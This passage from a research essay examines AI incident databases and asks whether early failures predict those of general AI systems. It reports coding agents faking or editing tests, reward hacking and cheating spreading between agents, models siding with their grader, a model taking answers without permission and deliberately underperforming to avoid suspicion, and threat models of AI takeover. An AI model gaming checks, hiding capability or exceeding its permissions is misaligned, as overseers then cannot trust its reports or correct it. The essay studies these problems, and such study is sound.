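- **The angry emoji.** Facebook was slow to stop rewarding angry reactions, although stopping cost it no activity.
- **Cheating by coding agents.** Developers lose customers' trust over it and have worked hard to stop it, but their models still cheat.
- **The 2010 crash.** The selling program cost its owner money, but exchanges and regulators made the main corrections.
- **British face searches.** False leads waste officers' time, yet police chiefs went back to the setting that produces more of them.
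- **Job and credit advertisements.** Meta extended its fairer delivery system to these without a court order, although the system makes advertising dearer.

The idea works better if we add the conditions that the deployer notices the failure and that someone knows how to fix it. The flattering update was easy to see and reverse, whereas the angry emoji's effect was hard for users to see and cheating by coding agents is hard to stop. With three explanations for only seven cases, though, we could explain almost any outcome, so the pattern needs checking against many more failures.

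### How the databases collect incidents

Three public collections contain thousands of possible cases. Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether an AI system played a part in an alleged harm or near-harm. Most entries are based on news articles. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that seven contributors, one listed only as "anonymous", had supplied more than 70% of the database's 657 incidents by May 2024.

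AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes public submissions and reviews them. Besides harms, it covers controversies, such as a company training an image generator on a competitor's pictures. It had 905 entries on the same date.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which automatically collects news in many languages, had about 19,565 entries in early December 2026. The total is large partly because it includes hazards, which are harms that might happen later. Entries for 2 December include Elon Musk's warning that AI could end humanity and a Swiss regulator's warning about cyberattacks on banks.

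Stanford HAI relies mainly on the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Editors keep adding older events, so both totals may still change. Additions have since sped up. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new records from May to July 2026, up from the 108 Atherton counted from November to January. By mid-November the newest record was number 1828, which implies about 210 more since the end of July.

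These increases don't show that AI fails more often per use. Business spending on generative AI rose roughly fivefold in the year to September 2026, and if use grew at a similar pace, the failure rate could have fallen. The OECD notes that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news.

The databases also miss most of what happens inside companies. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported at least one AI incident in 2025. If that share held for 10,000 organisations, they would have had at least 800 incidents, more than twice the database's worldwide total.

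The records also can't show how quickly deployers correct failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Since editors began tagging official responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. Incidents with an identifiable company behind them were not clearly more likely to get a response, and a response can be just a blog post. To measure the delay, researchers would need to know when the deployer learned of the problem and when it changed the system, but news articles seldom include either date.

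### Do incidents follow the money?

Annotators from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have sorted part of the AI Incident Database by sector. The next table compares their counts, from the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, with private investment in the closest categories.

| Sector | Incidents | Private AI investment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | $2.5 billion (marketing and digital advertising) |
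| Transport | 28 | $7.9 billion (autonomous vehicles) |
| Retail | 20 | $4.1 billion |
| Law enforcement | 16 | No category |
| Education | 15 | Under $2.5 billion |
| Health and social work | 15 | $11.8 billion |
| Finance and insurance | 7 | $9.1 billion |
| Defence | 2 | $5.3 billion |

The sectors rank differently by investment than by recorded failures. Across the seven sectors with an investment figure, the rank correlation is about −0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Chance could easily produce that with so few sectors, so the table doesn't support a positive or negative link between the two.

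Revenue better matches the incident counts for the top sector, information and communication, which includes social media, search and advertising, where Meta and Google earn most of their money. Paligo, a software vendor, later counted about 1,400 incidents in *The Anatomy of Harmful AI* and also ranked this sector first, with roughly one in five. AIAAIC's largest category is media, entertainment, sport and the arts, at 21%.

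Incident records don't match spending in the case of coding, which accounts for 44% of business spending on AI applications. Of the 148 records added from May to July 2026, Atherton placed only 11 in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, which includes criminals' attacks as well as agents' mistakes. A programmer who finds that an agent has faked a test usually fixes the code without telling the press.

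Sector labels are a weak basis for any of these comparisons. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fields for sector and type of harm are optional and that annotators fill them in inconsistently. The labelled incidents also span many years, while the investment figures cover only 2025.

Many of the recorded incidents involve deliberate misuse, which is a different problem. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the database's incidents, tagged 51% as intentional. Deepfake video was the most common purpose of the systems involved. In Atherton's batch, scams, political manipulation and synthetic sexual images account for 64 of the 148 records. When a fraudster clones a voice, the software does what he wants, so the case is not evidence of whether clicks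 or passed tests are bad proxies. A test of the link between money and failures should leave out such cases, or at least count them separately.

### What the records exaggerate and miss

Failures are much more likely to be reported in some sectors than in others. A car crash leaves a wreck and a police report, so it is more likely to be reported than a biased advertising auction. By May 2024 the AI Incident Database had 39 incidents involving Tesla as deployer and 36 involving Facebook, although Facebook had billions of users and Tesla had sold only a few million cars.

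Journalists also prefer companies and products that readers know. The Guardian was the most common source of reports in the database, followed by the Verge and the New York Times. The United States accounted for 47% of AIAAIC's entries, which reflects both where AI companies operate and what English-speaking contributors read.

What one editor chooses to search for can change how incident records are distributed across countries. After noticing manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, the editor, Atherton, searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new records from that quarter came from Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

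Failures in finance, by contrast, can go unrecorded, because a trading firm that loses money to faulty software can repair it in private. The 2010 crash became famous because the whole market saw it. HCLTech's *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* found no explicit reference to an AI incident in companies' filings with the US securities regulator, although a growing number mentioned AI as a risk. HCLTech sells technology services to banks, but its finding is consistent with the low counts in both databases.

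Infrastructure failures can also take years to appear in incident records. In February 2023, Google's earthquake alert system reportedly underestimated a major earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The AI Incident Database added this failure in mid-2026. In the same quarter, it added Kimberlee Williams's wrongful arrest, which had happened almost five years earlier, in 2021.

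The databases also count by event, which suits some failures much better than others. In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies hit bus shelters in Chicago within two days of each other, and each collision has its own record. The claim that pricing software helped petrol stations across California coordinate their prices from 2022 also has just one record. Each event counts once, regardless of the number of deaths, the money lost or the number of people affected.

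Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that harms which build up over months or years are unlikely to appear in either database, because both define an incident as a single event. That rule excludes much of what engagement ranking may have done to politics. Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents involving generative AI and found that most harmed people who had not used the system. Criminals' use of AI contributed heavily to this result, so it is weaker evidence that external harm is common than it first appears. The sample would also contain few cases of harm from flattery, because flattery harms users gradually.

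Careful readers can disagree about how serious an incident was. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Weighting incidents by severity would therefore replace the error from counting them all equally with error from inconsistent ratings.

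### How compulsory reporting changed the record for cars

Incident counts depend heavily on who has to report, as self-driving cars show. In June 2021 the US road-safety regulator ordered carmakers and operators to report crashes involving driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The first figures it published, covering roughly ten months to mid-May 2022, included 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems and 130 with self-driving ones. At the time, the AI Incident Database was recording fewer than 100 incidents a year for all kinds of AI worldwide.

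The regulator's order made reports much more likely for one technology in one country, so the counts don't show that cars caused five times as many failures as all other AI combined. A similar order for hospital software or hiring tools might move those sectors to the top of the list just as suddenly.

Compulsory reporting has biases of its own. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported driver-assistance crashes, but its cars send crash data to the company automatically, so Tesla learns of crashes that another carmaker might never hear about. A rule that covers only crashes also misses other failures. The AI Incident Database includes some of these from news reports, such as a Waymo robotaxi that reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and others that drove into closed construction zones on motorways.

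Official investigations add detail as well as numbers. Richards and colleagues describe a study that identified 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's culture, in the first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The researcher could identify them because public bodies had investigated the crash and published their reports. Most incidents in the database have only press coverage, which rarely explains what a system was rewarded for.

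The main advantage of studying self-driving cars is that distance is a natural measure of their use. If a company publishes its mileage, outsiders can calculate its crashes per million miles and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers on similar roads. Feeds, pricing systems and chatbots have no equally obvious unit of use.

### What company researchers study

Companies hold data that could fill many of these gaps, but they publish little about failures in everyday use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six US universities. The study used a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety or reliability, and searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses.

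Only 4% of company papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and errors in code. Company research focused on training models to behave well and testing them before release. The researchers blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that stresses rare catastrophes. They argue that the firms best able to observe harm have the least reason to publish evidence of it.

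The university papers weaken that explanation. Universities had no chatbots to sell, yet only 6% of their papers covered the same areas. They may have lacked data, since outsiders can't see companies' logs, but academic fashion could also explain the low share.

The choice of topics is better evidence about incentives than the totals are. The table converts the study's counts into rates, crediting each institution by its share of a paper's authors.

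| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Behaviour, including flattery, persuasion and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 3 | 4 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate and about misinformation at a third of the universities' rate. This resembles the pattern of correction in the seven cases, since inaccurate answers drive away paying customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. However, the companies' rates come from small numbers of papers, the equivalent of 24 on accuracy and 8 on misinformation.

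A keyword search also misses papers that describe a problem in other words, and the study excludes the safety documents that companies publish with new models. The period it covers ends a month before the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Companies have since published much more about sycophancy and reward hacking, so the shares for those subjects are probably out of date. Companies' work on advertising and hiring may have changed less.

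### Data for a proper test

A proper test would compare failures per use across domains. It would draw uses at random from companies' logs and have outsiders check them, so the results wouldn't depend on how likely a failure is to be reported. Strauss and colleagues propose graded access for this purpose. Approved academics would see limited samples with users' privacy protected, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand anything. Companies would need some legal protection, because their own logs could become evidence against them.

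If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, researchers would have to sample about 30,000 uses at random for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that system from one that fails twice as often, they would need roughly 240,000 uses of each. That is too many for people to read, so software would have to screen them, and the researchers would have to measure the software's errors.

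Common definitions matter just as much, because a false face match and a flattering reply are both failures, but a false match can put a person in jail. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) offers 29 criteria for describing incidents consistently across countries. Using them would make entries easier to compare, but incident reports would still leave out the uses in which nothing went wrong.

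Failure rates by domain would still leave the role of money uncertain, because medicine and advertising differ in far more than who pays. An experiment that varied the payment and kept the product the same would be more informative. OpenAI, for example, could remove advertisements for a random group of free ChatGPT users, train separate versions of the model on each group's behaviour, and let outsiders compare how often the two versions flatter people or promote products.

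## Whether early failures predict those of general systems

Better records would show how today's systems fail, but by themselves they would be of little use for predicting how a future system that writes code, sells insurance and advises patients would fail. There are three ways a failure in one line of business could predict that system's failures.

- **Recurring mechanism.** Later systems exploit the same kind of gap between a proxy and what the deployer wants, though the results may look different.
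- **Recurring harm.** Later systems hurt the same people in the same way, for example by hiding job advertisements from women.
- **Spillover.** Training on one narrow task changes how a system behaves on unrelated tasks.

Only spillover, in which a flaw learned in one task appears in another, requires a general system. It can happen in a language model because the model uses the same network for every task. A program that predicts clicks only outputs click probabilities, so a flaw it learns from advertisements can't affect other tasks.

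### Familiar mechanisms, different harms

The mechanism has recurred in most of the cases so far. Wang and colleagues attribute this to compression, meaning that any score reduces many qualities to one number, so different behaviours can earn the same reward. A valid proof and an invented argument may score equally, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. They expect systems under stronger optimisation to progress from exploiting surface features, such as length or flattery, to faking their reasoning, then to manipulating the judge, and finally to tampering with the tests.

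Chat assistants that flatter and coding agents that edit tests fit the two ends of that sequence. But every proxy leaves something out, so the hypothesis would fit almost any failure. It gives a deployer reason to look for gaps in a proxy, but the deployer can't use it to predict which gap a system will find or how much damage will follow.

Harms have carried over less reliably. Facebook's feed promoted angry posts, while the GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Someone who had studied Facebook's feed in 2019 might have expected chat assistants to make users angry. Harms seem likelier to recur when a new system does the same job as an older one and is paid for in the same way. Advertising sold by the click, for example, has spread from Facebook to ChatGPT.

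### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of spillover. They took language models already trained to behave well and trained them further on answers containing code with security flaws. According to the follow-up study *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic or otherwise troubling replies to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

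Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Flawed code alone therefore does not seem to be enough to cause the problem. The models apparently learned something from the circumstances in which an assistant supplies bad code, such as whether the user wanted it.

This shows that spillover is possible, but no customer pays for secretly insecure code, and the researchers chose the bad examples themselves. A November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic was closer to commercial practice because it examined reward hacking in the reinforcement learning used for production models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave on prompts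 unlike those in training. Anthropic's later experiment with 80 hackable training environments suggests the same.

Inoculation prompting permits the cheating during training. It resembles Betley's educational examples because the behaviour stays the same but no longer breaks an instruction. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy and cite later work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common fixes can hide the misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it. A developer who tests only ordinary chats could therefore conclude too early that the problem is gone.

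If how the model interprets the behaviour matters this much, a business that openly asks for one-sided sales copy may cause less spillover than one whose tests accidentally reward cheating. The experiments suggest this but did not test it.

### Models that side with their grader

A model trained by reinforcement learning might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever its grader (the program that scores it) rewards. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished between them by changing what a model believed about its grader.

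They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy trained on documents with those preferences swapped. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated:

grader gap = share of programs in a style when the grader favours it − share when the grader opposes it

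In both conditions the other party and the grader want opposite things, so a positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers chose trivial styles, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither choice would be better in itself.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. How the models resolved conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

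Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing the task. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
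|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any of the documents. It may have assumed all along that its grader rewarded finished tasks, a reasonable guess about most coding tests.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on unit tests. In one coding-style comparison, learning to cheat raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents mentioned none of the tricks these models had learned, so the cheating seems to have taught them a wider habit of pleasing the grader. However, this spillover was from one kind of programming behaviour to another.

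The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain in some of them. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) independently tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 may not have learned the habit, or the method may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because the documents needed a lot of adjustment before they changed behaviour reliably.

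*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the answer. A program in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. Conversely, a model may decide not to store a test's expected answers only because it thinks a grader would notice. That model is seeking reward but behaving well, so nobody would report an incident. A low count of early failures could therefore come from sound models or from models that judge correctly when someone is checking.

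### Why more varied training might favour reward-seeking

Developers increasingly describe training in the terms biologists use for evolution. A trait becomes more common if attempts that show it earn more reward than attempts that don't. The Price equation, borrowed from population genetics, divides the change in a trait's average level into two parts:

change in average = selection + transmission

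Selection measures how strongly the trait goes together with reward, and transmission covers changes in the trait itself as the model learns. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated whether it would rise or fall, but features differed in how far they moved and what path they took.

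Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a related framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026). It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work on all of them, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis using a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

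An invented example shows why. Suppose each kind of task has its own narrow trick, and a model can also work out what any grader checks. At first, the trick is 100 times as common as working out what the grader checks. Each time a habit is rewarded in a batch of training, it becomes 2% more common. Training lasts 300 batches, divided equally among the kinds of task. A narrow trick is rewarded only in batches of its own kind of task, while working out what the grader checks is rewarded in every batch.

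| Kinds of task | Batches per kind | Grader-guessing for each use of the narrow trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 60 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 2.1 |

With one kind of task, the trick and the habit of guessing the grader grow equally fast, and the trick remains much more common. With ten kinds, each trick gets little practice, and guessing the grader becomes about twice as common.

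The commercial mix could have a similar effect. If businesses start to buy agents for sales, accounting and legal work as readily as for coding, developers will probably train models on those tasks, each with its own grader. Each task would then add its own faults, and training on them together would also strengthen any habit that raises scores on all of them. Someone who studied each task separately would underestimate the combined effect.

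The invented example leaves out that honest work is also a general habit. When a grader rewards only good work, a model that does what the customer wants earns the same reward as one that guesses what the grader will reward, so training doesn't favour the second. A broader mix should favour reward-seeking mainly when many of its graders are flawed. Flawed graders may become more common over time if Menlo Ventures is right that money has gone first to work whose results agents can verify, because the jobs left for later would be harder to check.

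Early behaviour can still help developers make forecasts if they also consider the reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared predictions made before reinforcement learning with the results. How common a behaviour was at the start gave some indication of the outcome, but its prevalence could change dramatically. Predictions improved when they also included how much better the behaviour scored than its alternatives. By that logic, a rare early failure that earns a high reward deserves more attention than a common one that earns nothing.

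### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams whose members read each other's work, which gives bad behavior another way to spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench* and had faulty tests that agents could pass only by cheating. The rules again forbade cheating and let agents report the task instead.

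Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, but 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

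Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Seeing a cheat can apparently lead agents to think cheating is allowed and also show them how to do it, and rejection counters only the first effect.

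Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled "accepted". On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

The spread of cheating involved feedback, as the Flash Crash did. The selling program responded to trading volume that its own sales had helped to create, and an agent that copies a cheat adds another example for its teammates to read. Testing one program alone would not have revealed either problem. But traders affect each other through prices, and most lose money if they follow a bad trade, while an agent that copies an accepted cheat loses nothing. These agents also changed their behaviour after reading one file, whereas the simulated sellers learned very slowly.

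The timing of a warning matters, as it does with trading halts. In Vaid's teams, 20% still cheated after an honest agent's warning if the cheat carried no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

Differences between models may also help, just as differences between sellers weakened collusion. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating might spread more slowly in a team that mixed it with other models, but Vaid did not run live teams of this kind. Buyers also cannot rely on the brand, because in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied hacks far more often than an OpenAI model did.

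Cheating did not spread far in these experiments. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The models never changed, so a lasting effect would require another step, such as a developer training on the accepted cheats.

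Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also start cheating on their own. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. One agent found a flaw in the system that checked answers, and the exploit spread through a shared library of successful solutions. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the exploit under competitive pressure, while others objected. The agents had a channel for private complaints, but nobody was actively watching it.

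### Sudden changes and failures without precedent

Even an accurate record of early failures could mislead if behaviour changes abruptly as systems improve. Pan and colleagues tested for such changes in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an aeroplane game. For each flawed proxy reward, they trained models of different sizes and measured the proxy and true rewards separately. The largest model in each range had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

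In the motorway simulation, smaller models let a car join by slightly slowing the traffic already there. Models above a certain size left the car stuck on the ramp to raise the average speed. Someone who studied only the smaller models would have seen a controller that worked reasonably well, with no sign of this behaviour.

In the epidemic simulation, the proxy included public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger models imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed much sign of infection. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but people might resent strict rules when they could see little danger. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how much political cost should matter.

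Greater capability did not always worsen results, and its effect could depend on the kind of capability. One proxy in the aeroplane game seemed safe as models got larger, but it eventually lowered the true reward when a model was trained for longer. A developer who tests only one kind of capability increase could therefore miss a failure that another kind would reveal.

Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends won't catch every case of reward hacking. They propose comparing each new system's behaviour with that of a trusted, weaker one. They tested small programs in simple worlds, so their results show that sudden changes can happen but not how often to expect them in commercial models.

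Some failures also depend on a system understanding that it is being trained or tested. Feeds, face searches and the 2010 selling program could not fail in this way, because they had no concept of a grader. Højmark and colleagues describe an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, that obtained a task's answers without permission and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious. A monitor of internal activity in another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

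Data on clicks and comments can't provide a base rate for this kind of concealment. Early failures of chat assistants and coding agents are better evidence because those systems are capable of it. For forecasting, a failed system's similarity to the next one probably matters more than how many years of incidents its industry has recorded.

### What the main positions expect

In *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would make people much better at achieving what they can measure than at achieving what they want. For instance, police could reduce reported crime without preventing crime. He expected people to notice such problems at first and fix them with better measures and extra rules. As systems became more complex, these fixes would become too hard to devise, and people would gradually lose influence over where society was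 going.

The essay's second half described systems that seek influence because doing so helped them succeed in training. Christiano warned that if people corrected small failures promptly, they might see no medium-sized failure before a very large one. If so, a long run of minor incidents, each followed by a repair, would not be a good reason to feel reassured.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that research on employers and their agents gives little reason to expect disaster merely because agents become more intelligent. In that research, employers usually lose something to an agent who knows more than they do, but the loss is limited. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that this research is weak evidence either way, because its models rarely include employers who fail to anticipate what an agent might do. The cases in earlier sections include both limited losses and unanticipated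 behavior. Customers who found fake solutions could limit their losses by changing supplier, but OpenAI did not anticipate how strongly its April 2025 update would flatter people.

Christiano has since become more alarmed. Forbes Australia reported that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano described a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano worries that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. The results on o3 and on cheating by coding agents support the second concern, but they don't show that gaming a grader leads to taking power, or that a takeover would happen within three years.

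Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most known reward hacking has been harmless, but deny that this is reassuring. They study fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In their model, a designer sends a very capable system a message about what people want, and the system finds the policy that maximises its imperfect version of those wants. Under the conditions they set out, the message would have to be impractically long to avoid catastrophe.

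They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between two simple cases. In the first, a robot with random, untrained controls falls over and leaves the world about as good as it was. In the second, a superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, with terrible results for nearly everyone.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An incompetent agent might cause small problems, but it would struggle to get even one change approved. A far more competent one could find extreme ways to score well on a count of outages and a set of simulated tests. They also show that limiting a system's ability by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results. On this view, we should expect harmless early incidents whether or not catastrophe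 lies ahead, so those incidents can't establish whether it does.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model suggests that the argument applies less directly when people can change the objective in time. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how quickly developers can detect and replace a bad objective. Facebook took three years to correct its weighting of the angry emoji, which suggests that this process can be slow.

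Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on how organisations use AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that a system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone gave it control over serious decisions. Early failures would then filter out systems that misread simple instructions before they reached that stage. A system that behaves well only when it expects to be checked could still get through. Narayanan and Kapoor regarded such deception as an engineering problem that developers could detect and correct.

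They updated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects, and see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

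| Position | What early incidents should show | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Many visible failures that people repair, while goals that are hard to measure suffer | Steady improvement in what people want, as well as in what they measure |
| Hanson | Limited losses, much like those from human agents | Losses that grow sharply as systems become more capable |
| Marklund and colleagues | Mostly harmless failures, whatever comes later | Extremely capable systems that pursue fixed outcome-based goals without catastrophe |
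| Narayanan and Kapoor | Failures that depend on how organisations use AI and fall when controls improve | Serious failures that persist under good controls |

Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the deletion of a live database at Replit and the wrongful arrests in Detroit well, since ordinary controls would probably have prevented them. It fits cheating by coding agents less well, because the cheating persists despite developers' efforts to stop it.
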